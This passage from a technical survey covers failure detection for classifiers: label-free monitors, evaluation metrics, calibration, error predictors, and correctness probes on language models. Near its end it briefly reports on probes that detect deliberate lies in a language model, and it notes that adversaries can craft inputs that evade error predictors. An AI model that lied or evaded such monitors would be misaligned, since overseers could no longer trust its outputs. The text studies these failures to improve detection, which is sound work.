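Zhang and colleagues tested this with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step, allowing a total false-alarm probability of 25%. They gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, and the classifier's average loss passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at around step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled images did so at step 800. A monitor with no labels raised no alarm during the test. In a similar test with a language model answering questions, the loss passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step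 500 with both kinds of input and 530 with labelled inputs only. The second model therefore makes detection somewhat faster, but detection depends mostly on the true labels.

Averaging from the start also delays the alarm. If a classifier's error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 20%, the running average takes another 250 steps to reach 8%, even if every error is known.

The labelled inputs have to be a random sample of everything the classifier receives. A hospital already gets labels for the images it refers to a pathologist, but those all have high predicted risk. The pathologist would have to check some accepted images too, to find the errors the classifier made confidently.

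#### Disagreement-based monitoring

D3M, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, doesn't predict the loss. It measures how much slightly different versions of the classifier disagree, in three stages:

1. **Train.** Train the classifier on labelled data with a last layer that produces a probability distribution over the logits instead of single values. The average prediction is the classifier's answer.
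2. **Calibrate.** Take a random batch of familiar inputs, without labels. Draw many alternative sets of answers from the distribution and record the largest share of the batch on which any set disagrees with the classifier. Repeat this for many batches.
3. **Deploy.** Compute the same figure for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

D3M needs labels only for the initial training, and the user can discard the training data afterwards. However, it requires a special last layer, so a hospital could not add it to a purchased classifier that it cannot retrain.

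The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm on three datasets where the classifier was known to do worse. Detectron, an earlier method that also measures disagreement, needs the original training data and must train more models during use.

| Data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
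| New CIFAR-10-style photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

D3M did nearly as well as Detectron on the tissue images but was less reliable on the heart records, where its detection rate varied widely between repeated runs. Nguyen and colleagues also tested it on hospital records collected over several years. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed over that time, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on increasing shares of patients outside that range, accuracy fell and D3M detected the drop.

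D3M's theoretical guarantees for harmful shifts depend on assumptions about how the data change, including that versions of the classifier disagree more when accuracy falls. If every version gives the same wrong answer with high confidence, disagreement stays low and D3M raises no alarm.

The false-alarm rate also applies to each batch separately. A hospital that ran the check every week at the 10% level would get about five false alarms a year from a classifier that was working normally. A 1% level would reduce this to about one every two years, but the check would miss more real failures.

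## Testing the detector on familiar data

The first test of a failure detector uses labelled data from the same source as the classifier's training data. Softmax confidence is hard to beat on such data, so the test has to show whether the error predictor adds anything to it. The differences between the two are often small enough for a flaw in the test to hide or reverse them.

### A test procedure

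1. Divide the labelled data into four parts. Train the classifier on the first and the error predictor on the second. Use the third to choose settings, such as a temperature or a refusal threshold, and keep the fourth for the final test.
2. Compare the error predictor with the highest softmax probability, the entropy of the probabilities, and an ensemble of separately trained networks. Also test the predictor combined with softmax confidence.
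3. Repeat the whole procedure, including the classifier's training, at least five times with different random starting weights.
4. Draw several hundred random resamples of the test set, with replacement, and compute the difference between the predictor and each baseline on every one. If the difference often changes sign, the test set is too small to separate them.

A fair comparison also gives the baselines the labels used to train the error predictor. The user can train a second classifier on the first two parts of the data together and score its predictions by softmax confidence. If this lets fewer errors through, the extra labels were more useful for training the classifier than for training the error predictor.

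The two softmax scores are almost interchangeable when there are few classes. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a rank correlation between them that rounds to 1.000 on a ten-class image task. With a hundred classes they can differ, so including both is safer.

Rounding can make the softmax baseline look much worse than it is. When one logit is far larger than the others, 32-bit arithmetic can round the highest probability to exactly 1, so many answers get the same confidence score. Jaeger and colleagues found rounding errors on 82% of CIFAR-10 test images with a vision transformer. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 85.9% to 94.9%. An error predictor with an AUROC of 90% would therefore outperform the baseline only if the baseline were computed in 32-bit arithmetic.

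Repeated runs matter because results can vary between runs by as much as the gain being measured. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 three times each. The standard deviation of softmax confidence's AUROC ranged from 0.15 to 0.96 points across the networks. The 2019 confidence network's gain on the same dataset was 0.6 points.

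Comparing many scores also produces some differences by chance. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 scores on 500 resamples of each test set. Thirteen scores make 78 pairs, so at the usual 5% significance level about four pairs would look different even if all the scores were equally good. Traub and colleagues therefore used a stricter level to account for the number of comparisons.

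The right measure depends on the question:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the detector rank one fixed classifier's failures above its successes? | AUROC |
| Which classifier and detector together let the fewest errors through? | Area under the risk-coverage curve, or its generalized version |
| How many errors remain at the coverage the user has chosen? | Selective risk at that coverage |
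| Are the predicted losses on the right scale? | Mean squared error, compared with the self-entropy estimate |

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at every level of coverage. The area under it, or AURC, is the average of these risks. With $N$ test inputs, sorted from the lowest predicted risk to the highest, it is

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell_i$$

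where $\ell_i$ is the true loss on input $i$. The inner sum divided by $k$ is the selective risk when the user accepts the $k$ answers with the lowest predicted risk. Lower values are better, and a score that carries no information has an AURC equal to the classifier's overall error rate. The loss is usually 0–1, but *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends allowing other losses, since accuracy is a poor measure when some classes are rare or when the task is to label every pixel.

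Undetected errors become rarer if the classifier makes fewer errors or the detector catches more of them. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure because it reflects both, whereas AUROC reflects only detection.

### When joint training changes the classifier

AUROC measures how well a detector's scores separate a classifier's errors from its correct predictions. Different classifiers make different errors, so AUROCs measured on them are not directly comparable. Joint training can even raise a detector's AUROC by making the classifier worse.

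Suppose a classifier trained alone gets one of ten inputs wrong. Its error predictor gives that input the third-highest risk score, below two inputs the classifier gets right and above the other seven. After joint training, the scores are in the same order, but the classifier also gets the two highest-scored inputs wrong.

| | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1–7 (lowest predicted risk) | right | right |
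| Input 8 | wrong | wrong |
| Inputs 9 and 10 | right | wrong |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| AUROC | 78% | 100% |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Selective risk at 90% coverage | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Selective risk at 100% coverage | 10% | 30% |
| AURC | 0.034 | 0.065 |

Joint training raises the AUROC to 100%, but this doesn't help users, because at every level of coverage the jointly trained classifier lets through at least as many errors as the classifier trained alone. The AURC, for which lower is better, is almost twice as high after joint training.

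*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* found something similar on ImageNet with two evidential methods, which train a classifier to output a distribution over possible class probabilities. Measured by AUROC, these methods ranked errors considerably better than ordinary training did. But their classifiers were less accurate, so they lost this advantage when the measure was the accuracy of accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage.

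A common variant, excess AURC, subtracts the AURC the same classifier would have with a perfect ranking. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses it to compare detectors on networks of different accuracy. In the example above, excess AURC is 0.024 for the classifier trained alone and zero after joint training, so it gives the worse system the better score, as AUROC does. It is meant to measure only ranking, but Traub and colleagues point out that it still depends partly on the classifier's accuracy.

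### How much a confident error should count

AURC weights the most confident errors heavily. An error at position $r$ in the order raises the selective risk at every coverage from $r/N$ up, and raises it most when few answers have been accepted. Among 10,000 inputs, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as one in the middle.

Traub and colleagues show that this can reverse a comparison. On CIFAR-10, one method had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. A handful of confident errors among 446 failures caused the worse score. The images involved were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the score partly reflected faults in the dataset.

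Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones. An error in first place then counts twice as much as one in the middle. For the 0–1 loss, and with $a$ for accuracy, AUGRC has a simple form:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

AUGRC is 0.025 for the classifier trained alone in the example and 0.045 after joint training, so it ranks the two in the same order as AURC. AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. In published rankings of 13 methods, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

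AURC is still reasonable for a user who plans to accept only a small share of answers, because the most confident errors matter most to that user. The user should first check the labels of those errors.

### Whether better calibration detects more failures

Zhu and colleagues asked whether a classifier with better-calibrated confidence is also better at detecting its own failures. They tested five training methods and temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Focal loss gives more weight to hard examples. The table gives the results for a ResNet-110, with AURC multiplied by 1,000, so 10 means an average selective risk of 1%.

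| Training method | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, AURC | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 9.9 | 85.0% | 93.9 |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 15.1 | 84.0% | 95.0 |
| Label smoothing | 81.9% | 24.5 | 82.9% | 111.2 |
| Focal loss | 90.7% | 10.7 | 84.2% | 96.6 |

On CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the expected calibration error from 4.1% to 3.0%, and focal loss lowered it to 1.6%. Neither improved failure detection, and mixup made it clearly worse. The results on ImageNet were similar. When Zhu and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on validation data, it made detection slightly worse. Even fitting it on the test set, which gives it an unfair advantage, barely improved detection.

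A classifier can become less overconfident in more than one way. Suppose it is right on 94% of images, with an average confidence of 99% in its right answers and 80% in its wrong ones. Its overall average confidence is 97.9%, about four points above its accuracy. Lowering the confidence of the right answers to 94.9% would fix the average but bring right and wrong answers closer together. Lowering the confidence of the wrong answers to 16% would also fix the average, and would make them easy to detect. Zhu and colleagues found that mixup and label smoothing mostly lowered the confidence of right answers.

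Their own figures also contain an exception. On CIFAR-100, mixup gave a lower AURC than ordinary training for three of the four networks. With a wide ResNet, the AURC fell from 52.0 to 50.5 even though mixup ranked errors slightly less well, with the AUROC falling from 87.8% to 87.5%. The AURC improved because the network made fewer errors. Its accuracy rose from about 80% to 81%, judging by the AURC that a perfect ranking would have given.

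### Learned confidence against plain softmax

Jaeger and colleagues compared twelve scores on the same type of convolutional network, usually over five training runs. The scores included the confidence network of Corbière and colleagues and softmax confidence averaged over 50 passes with dropout on, a low-compute substitute for an ensemble. The table gives AURC on familiar test data, again multiplied by 1,000.

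| Data | Softmax confidence | Entropy | Softmax with dropout | Confidence network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 62.3 | 62.7 | 52.6 | 143 |
| Everyday objects (BREEDS) | 8.19 | 8.21 | 7.79 | 8.30 |
| Tissue images (CAMELYON) | 10.1 | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.59 | 5.23 | 5.32 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.85 | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 |

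The confidence network beat plain softmax on three datasets and lost on three. It did best on tissue images, where it halved the AURC, though results there varied so much that Jaeger and colleagues ran that experiment ten times. It did worst on wildlife photographs, where the AURC more than doubled. Softmax with dropout beat plain softmax on every dataset and beat the confidence network on all but tissue images.

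On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the confidence network had a better AUROC than softmax with dropout, both in the original paper and when Jaeger and colleagues repeated the comparison. But softmax with dropout had a better AURC, because dropout also made the classifier more accurate. The difference in AURC is clear on CIFAR-100 but too small to mean much on CIFAR-10.

#### Later comparisons

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* revisited the question on a larger scale in 2024. It trained 18 methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, chose each one's settings on validation data, and ran the best settings with five random seeds. The methods included one head that predicts the loss and another that predicts whether the answer is right. Most methods had an AUROC within 1.4 points of an ordinary network's. The paper names three exceptions. The two evidential methods did better, and a detector of unusual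 inputs could not separate right from wrong answers on familiar images.

More recent work has mostly tested scores based on hidden-layer features instead of trained loss predictors, with similar results. *ShiftGuard* combined softmax confidence and entropy with a measure of distance from the training features, and the combination detected errors less well than the softmax scores alone. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews careful evaluations and concludes that elaborate alternatives rarely beat scores computed from the logits.

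Shin and Kim offer an explanation. Softmax confidence reduces a network's features to one number. For a vision transformer with 768 features, there are 767 directions in which a small change leaves that number practically the same, so other detectors could add plenty of information. But they mostly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which softmax confidence already reflects. In one experiment, comparing each image with its predicted class instead of with all the training images raised the AUROC of a distance score by 5.6 points, but only about 0.2 points of that gain remained once they combined the score with softmax confidence.

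They also used ordinary validation images to choose how much weight to give the distance score. The best mixture gave softmax 95% of the weight for networks whose softmax confidence already ranked errors well, and 70% for the weakest. A learned predictor that looks good alone may therefore add little to a score the user already has, so the procedure above tests the combination.

Lafon and colleagues achieved the clearest recent success for a learned predictor, with CLIP as the classifier. They agree that existing methods struggle to beat the highest-probability baseline, and that this baseline is strong when the classifier is accurate enough. Unlike most others, their predictor had the benefit of training on labelled examples of tasks for which CLIP had received no specific training. Given the theorem that links a loss predictor's advantage to faults in the classifier, a user who could retrain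 CLIP might use the same labels to correct its probabilities.

### MetaErr

*MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that a learned error predictor consistently beats softmax confidence. The predictor is a separate ResNet-50 that receives only the image and predicts whether the base model will classify it correctly. It is trained on the base model's right and wrong answers on a held-out set. Since it doesn't use the base model's output, it can also run first and avoid computing a classification that would probably be wrong.

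The detector was tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with results averaged over three runs. The base model was a GoogLeNet deliberately trained to low accuracy (64.1%, 23.2% and 19.6%, respectively). The baselines were random order, softmax confidence, two scores based on repeated random passes, an energy score computed from the logits, and a score based on feature density. Ensembles were left out. The table gives the accuracy of accepted answers on CIFAR-10, next to the highest accuracy any ranking could reach, which is the base model's accuracy divided by the coverage.

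| Coverage | Highest possible | Softmax confidence | MetaErr | MetaErr and softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 70% | 91.5% | 90.9% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.1% | 78.8% | 80.1% | 81.1% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 70.2% | 71.2% | 72.2% |

The margin over softmax is about one point, but these figures cannot all be right, because the combined score exceeds the limit at 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. It also exceeds the limit on the other two datasets, as do some baselines. On SVHN at 30% coverage, for example, the energy score reaches 69.0%, above the limit of 65.2%.

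MetaErr on its own stays within a few hundredths of a point of the limit at almost every coverage, so its ranking is nearly perfect. That would be extraordinary for a network that takes only the image as input and was trained for five epochs. One of the dropout scores did no better than random order, although dropout worked well for Jaeger and colleagues. The most likely explanation is an error in the evaluation, so the comparison is not good evidence that MetaErr beats softmax confidence.

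Even if the figures are correct, they would be weak evidence of how well the detector works in ordinary use. A ten-class network with 19.6% accuracy may give the same answer for most images, and predicting when it is right then only requires recognising that one class.

Totakura and Chakraborty also used the meta-model to choose which of a classifier's own guesses to add to its training data. With 10% of CIFAR-10 labelled, the final accuracy was 47.4%, against 45.6% for the best alternative, even though half the labels were used for the meta-model. With 1% labelled, there was no gain. These results do not depend on the accuracy-coverage figures and suggest that the meta-model learns something useful.

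### How much a learned predictor adds

For an image classifier trained on its own task, a learned predictor's AUROC on familiar data is usually within about one and a half points of softmax confidence's, either above or below. By the AUGRC formula, a classifier with 94% accuracy and an AUROC of 93% lets through an average of 57 errors per 10,000 inputs across all levels of coverage. Raising the AUROC to 94% reduces this to 52, while raising the accuracy to 95% instead reduces it to 46, about twice the improvement. Using labels or computation to improve the classifier will therefore often be better than using them to improve the predictor.

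Larger gains do occur on familiar data. Qiu and Miikkulainen's Gaussian process beat softmax confidence on most of their small datasets, so the pessimistic results for image networks do not hold in every setting.

Advocates of learned predictors also reply that these comparisons use classification, the one kind of task where the network's own output already provides a good confidence score. Learned predictors have brought larger gains on tasks where the output is not a single class, as in Yoo and Kweon's pose estimation test and Chan's detection of orientation errors.

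The quality head of Segment Anything, Meta's image segmentation model, is the best-known example. A user clicks on a point and the model outlines the object there. A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the whole person, so the model can return several outlines, and a small head predicts the quality of each. The target is the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines divided by the total area they cover. If the predicted outline covers 100 pixels, the correct one covers 120 and they share 90, the value is 90/130, or 69%. The system uses these predictions to rank the outlines and discard poor ones. Totakura and Chakraborty propose the same target for extending MetaErr to segmentation.

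This is a good reason to train a predictor, but the predictor still needs to be compared with a baseline. A segmentation network computes a probability for each pixel, which is enough to estimate the overlap roughly without another model. Suppose the 100 pixels inside an outline have an average probability of 90%, and the probabilities of all the pixels outside add up to 10. The expected shared area is then 90 pixels and the expected combined area is 110, so the estimated overlap is about 82%. A quality head should beat this estimate on held-out images before a user credits it with detecting anything that the pixel probabilities miss.

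## Where error predictors fail on unfamiliar data

An error predictor is itself a trained network, so it is least reliable on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Classifiers also tend to make more mistakes on these inputs, so this is where users most need the predicted loss to be high, but training does little to ensure that it will be.

Training fits the predictor only to its labelled examples, so its output for a very different input depends on how it happens to extrapolate. Suppose the labelled photographs have a brightness $b$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the classifier's average loss falls linearly from 0.6 for the darkest to 0.2 for the brightest. A linear predictor would learn $0.6 - 2(b-0.4)$. For an overexposed photograph of brightness 0.9, it would return −0.4, which is lower than any possible loss, even though overexposure has erased most of the animal.

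Predicted losses sometimes rise on unfamiliar data, as PRoFILE's did on corrupted photographs. But Singh and colleagues' raga detector did worse than softmax confidence on recordings from a new archive. Statistical guarantees for a refusal threshold can also fail, because they depend on new inputs resembling the calibration data.

### Features that leave out the telling detail

An error predictor attached to a classifier's hidden layers can only use the information in those layers. If two inputs produce the same hidden-layer values, $\phi(x)=\phi(x')$, then any predictor of the form $g(\phi(x))$ predicts the same loss for both, even if the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other.

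Suppose a network learned to distinguish apes from bears using photographs of orangutans and black bears. Colour alone separates them, so the last hidden layer may contain a lot of information about colour and little about the shape of the face. A reddish-brown bear then produces nearly the same values in that layer as an orangutan. The classifier confidently labels it "ape", and the error predictor predicts a low loss, as it would for an easily classified orangutan. Earlier layers may still contain information about the shape of the face, but training would not have pushed a predictor that used them to take shape into account, because the classifier's reliance on colour never caused an error in training.

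Shin and Kim provide related evidence, although they did not test this cause directly. Their detector, CANARY, looks for signs of error in the last hidden layer that softmax confidence leaves out:

1. Take the hidden-layer values of the training images that the classifier got right, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most. Remove these directions and keep the remainder, called the residual.
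2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
3. Compare the image with validation images that the classifier got right. Let $s_m$ be the share with lower softmax confidence and $s_r$ the share with a larger distance.
4. Combine the two as $w\ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$, where a lower score means a higher risk of error.

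Suppose image A has $s_m = 0.6$ and $s_r = 0.01$, so the classifier is fairly confident but the residual is very unusual. Image B has $s_m = 0.2$ and $s_r = 0.5$. With $w = 0.7$, the scores are −1.74 for A and −1.33 for B, so A counts as riskier despite its higher confidence. With $w = 0.95$, the scores are −0.72 for A and −1.56 for B, so B counts as riskier.

Shin and Kim tested CANARY with five networks, each on 77 sets of unfamiliar images. Most sets contained artificially corrupted images, and the others contained unusually difficult photographs and artistic renditions. The table compares CANARY's average AUROC for three of the networks with that of an older method, which measures distance to the nearest training images of any class.

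| Network | Softmax confidence | Older distance method | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37% | 49.39% | 85.45% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31% | 52.51% | 85.76% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18% | 68.37% | 84.06% |

CANARY's AUROC matched or exceeded that of softmax confidence in 379 of the 385 tests, and was never more than 0.02 points lower. CANARY is therefore safe to add, but the gains are small. The last hidden layer evidently contains some information about confident errors that softmax confidence doesn't capture, but CANARY recovers little of it. The experiment can't show how much detail the network had discarded before that layer, because CANARY uses the same last layer as the classifier.

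CANARY also misses errors on images that look typical of the wrong class, as Shin and Kim acknowledge. It misses the reddish-brown bear, for example, because the image's hidden-layer values are close to those of correctly classified orangutans.

### New classes and the skin-lesion study

If an input comes from a new class, every label the classifier can give it is wrong. Narayanaswamy and colleagues studied this problem with skin lesions, where a clinic may well see a condition that was not in the training data.

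The researchers used ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 lesion images in eight categories. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 network for 50 epochs, with and without a loss estimator. The estimator's design was similar to that of Yoo and Kweon's module, and they trained it jointly with the classifier using a pairwise ranking loss with a weight of 0.5. Because some lesions are much rarer than others, they gave rare categories more weight when training both versions of the classifier.

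The first test measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-category accuracies. Over three trials, it was 77.9% with the loss estimator and 73.1% without it. The standard deviations were 1.5 and 0.6 points, so the gain is probably real. But the only comparison was with the same network trained without an estimator, and another auxiliary task might have improved the shared layers just as much.

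For the second test, the researchers trained new classifiers on five of the eight categories and measured how well they could separate images of those five from six sets of outside images. The detector was ODIN, a modified form of softmax confidence. ODIN applies temperature scaling and takes the highest resulting probability, $S(x)$. It then shifts every pixel by a small amount $\eta$ in the direction that raises this probability:

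$$\hat x = x + \eta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x)\big)$$

ODIN runs the network again on $\hat x$ and flags the image if the new confidence is low. Using $\hat x$ helps because confidence tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

The last two columns of the table show the share of outside images that ODIN accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Outside images | AUROC, classifier alone | AUROC, with loss estimator | Accepted, classifier alone | Accepted, with loss estimator |
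|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer tissue | 87.3% | 96.4% | 51.4% | 17.9% |
| Lesions behind a black box | 90.7% | 98.7% | 36.4% | 5.2% |
| Lesion images about 70% covered | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 79.0% | 87.6% | 71.1% | 47.4% |
| Clinical photographs of healthy skin | 82.6% | 92.2% | 65.6% | 35.1% |
| Patches of skin from lesion images | 87.1% | 95.7% | 56.0% | 21.6% |

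Joint training improved detection on every set except the one where detection was already perfect. The researchers tuned ODIN's two settings on the cancer tissue, so that row is a less independent test than the others. Even with the loss estimator, ODIN accepted almost half of the everyday photographs as skin lesions.

The hardest test used the three lesion categories left out of training: benign keratosis, vascular lesions and squamous cell carcinoma. ODIN's AUROC was 65.3% with joint training and 56.3% without it. This is a clear improvement, but detection was still weak. Even with joint training, ODIN would wrongly rate the familiar lesion as more unusual in about a third of random pairs of one new and one familiar lesion.

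The study shows that training with a loss estimator can produce a classifier on which ODIN works better. It does not test whether the predicted loss itself detects new lesions, because ODIN uses only the classifier's softmax output and the loss estimator plays no part once training ends. That test would have required ranking the same images by predicted loss.

The estimator would likely do worse on such a test because it learned from confusions among five known categories. A squamous cell carcinoma that looks like a textbook case of one of those categories would probably get a low predicted loss. Holding out whole classes when collecting errors, as Lahlou and colleagues did, would at least give the estimator examples of this kind of failure.

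### A changed relation between inputs and labels

A classifier's error can also rise when its inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. Suppose 10% of a hospital's tissue images in some group show a tumour, and the classifier gives each image in the group a 0.1 probability of tumour. The expected squared loss is 0.09, and a good error predictor returns that value. Under a new diagnostic standard, borderline tissue also counts as tumour, which raises the share to 60%. The expected loss is now 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49, but the error predictor still returns 0.09 because the images and the classifier's output haven't changed.

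No monitor that relies only on inputs and outputs can detect this, however well it is trained. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, demonstrated the point with tabular models. A prior-fitted network, or PFN, is a pretrained model that receives labelled rows of a table together with new rows, and predicts the missing labels without further training. Their monitor, CALD, checks batches of 128 rows:

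1. Set aside some familiar labelled rows, called the anchor set.
2. Briefly fine-tune the PFN's output layers to keep giving right answers on the anchor set while changing its own answers on the new batch.
3. Record the loss on the anchor set. On a familiar batch the two goals conflict, which keeps this loss high. On a shifted batch they tend to conflict less, so the loss is lower.
4. Raise an alarm if the anchor loss is lower than in, say, 95% of familiar batches.

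The researchers made two kinds of change to ten datasets. One altered the proportions of the classes. The other swapped the meanings of the class labels without changing the inputs, so most of the model's answers became wrong. The table shows the AUROC for telling changed batches from familiar ones on five of the datasets.

| Data | No change | Changed class proportions | Swapped labels | Fall in accuracy after swap |
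|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 51% | 98% | 51% | 65 points |
| Waterbirds | 56% | 92% | 56% | 98 points |
| PACS (photographs and drawings) | 60% | 100% | 57% | 97 points |
| Diabetes Readmission | 55% | 58% | 54% | 77 points |
| Covertype | 57% | 100% | 79% | 87 points |

On nine of the ten datasets, swapping the labels changed the AUROC by no more than three points, although accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. Covertype was the exception because the sampling procedure also slightly changed its inputs. The result follows from the experiment's design, since CALD received the same inputs as before, but it still illustrates how large an undetected failure can be.

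The paper lists five problems outside its method's scope: changed class proportions, changed relations between inputs and labels, new classes, adversarial inputs and engineering errors. CALD detected the changed class proportions on seven of the ten datasets, with an AUROC of at least 92%, because a different mix of classes usually changes the mix of inputs too. Only a change in the relation between inputs and labels that leaves the inputs unchanged is undetectable in principle without new labels. The remedy is to keep labelling a small random sample of the inputs that arrive in use.

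### Inputs altered by an adversary

An adversary can change an input slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Gasimov (2026), in a thesis on traffic sign recognition, notes that such changes can also evade detectors that rely on softmax probabilities. An error predictor that shares the classifier's features may have the same weakness.

A second network is not a full defence either, because an adversary who knows about the error predictor can look for input changes that make the classifier wrong while keeping the predicted loss low. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, acknowledge this limitation in their own monitor, which they tested only on naturally occurring changes.

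A detector's average performance on ordinary data is a poor measure of the risk from adversaries. If it catches 99 of 100 ordinary failures, most users will rarely encounter the one it misses, but an adversary would look for inputs like it. Training on known attacks can help against similar ones, but a new kind of attack is still unfamiliar data.

### Correctness probes on language models

Language models provide a large-scale test of whether error predictors work on new tasks. A correctness probe is a small error predictor that uses a language model's hidden-layer values to estimate whether the model's answer is right. Probes need little computation, and many work well on questions similar to their training questions.

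In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes trained on similar factual questions worked on each other's data, but in most other cases a probe applied to a new task did much worse than one trained on that task.

A linear probe scores an answer by its position along one direction in the space of hidden-layer values, so Azizian and colleagues could compare the directions for different tasks. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Probes with more similar directions also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. The researchers attribute the failures to the different directions, but similarity in direction explains only about a third of the variation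 in how well probes transferred.

Error predictors can perform worse even on a new dataset for the same task. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, used probes to predict errors by Google's Gemma-3-4B model before it produced the first word of an answer. For medical questions, the average AUROC was 62.4% on the probe's own dataset and 55.8% on other medical datasets. For questions about a given passage, it fell from 75.9% to 70.9%. Probes transferred between the medical and reading tasks averaged 50.0% in one direction and 48.9% in the other, no better than guessing.

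A probe can even do worse than guessing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an AUROC of 39–66% on three other datasets and 18–47% on HaluEval, another test of factual errors. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 99%, so its errors are detectable. At an AUROC of 18%, a detector would mostly reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Reversing the scores would fix this, but the user would need labels from the new task to know that they needed reversing.

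#### Why some probes transfer better

Part of the problem may be that probes learn shortcuts. If wrong answers in the training data tend to be longer, for example, a probe can do well by estimating length. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, designed their labels to remove such shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to say whether that word was correct:

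| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 1 |
| Right | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

When each combination appears equally often, neither the length of an answer nor the added word alone predicts the label. The probe has to combine the word with information about whether the answer is right.

The researchers trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested on two other datasets without retraining. The table compares the AUROC with that of ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers.

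| Language model | HaluEval, ordinary | HaluEval, balanced | PopQA, ordinary | PopQA, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.4% | 74.5% | 54.1% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.4% | 71.0% | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.7% | 67.8% | 58.5% | 57.3% |

Balanced labels helped in five of six cases. But the two kinds of probe also used hidden-layer values from different positions in the text, so the labels may not account for the whole gain. All three datasets contain short factual questions, so this tests the probes on new data more than on a new kind of task.

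Training on several datasets is another option. *The Confidence Manifold* found that joint training raised the AUROC on unseen datasets by 23 to 42 points for three larger models, but by at most about 5 points for GPT-2 models. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, it still performed well below a probe trained on the seventh task. These findings are compatible because the first study compares joint training with a very weak single-dataset probe, and the second compares it with the best available one. The tasks also differed, since Azizian and colleagues included mathematics.

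Joint training raised the score of Jafar and colleagues' medical probes from 55.8% to 62.7%, close to the 63.7% scored by probes trained on the target dataset. Using only 250 of the 2,560 hidden-layer values raised it further, to 68.9%. A random choice of 250 values did almost as well, at 67.8%, so most of this further gain came from limiting how closely the probe could fit details of its training data, rather than from a general sign of error in the chosen values.

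*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) looks at truthfulness more broadly, including deliberate lies. It reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 95% on the kind of data they were trained on, but that a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 28% on ordinary true and false statements. A single probe trained on every kind did well on all of them, but this doesn't show how it would do on a kind missing from its training data.

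### Features from an outside model

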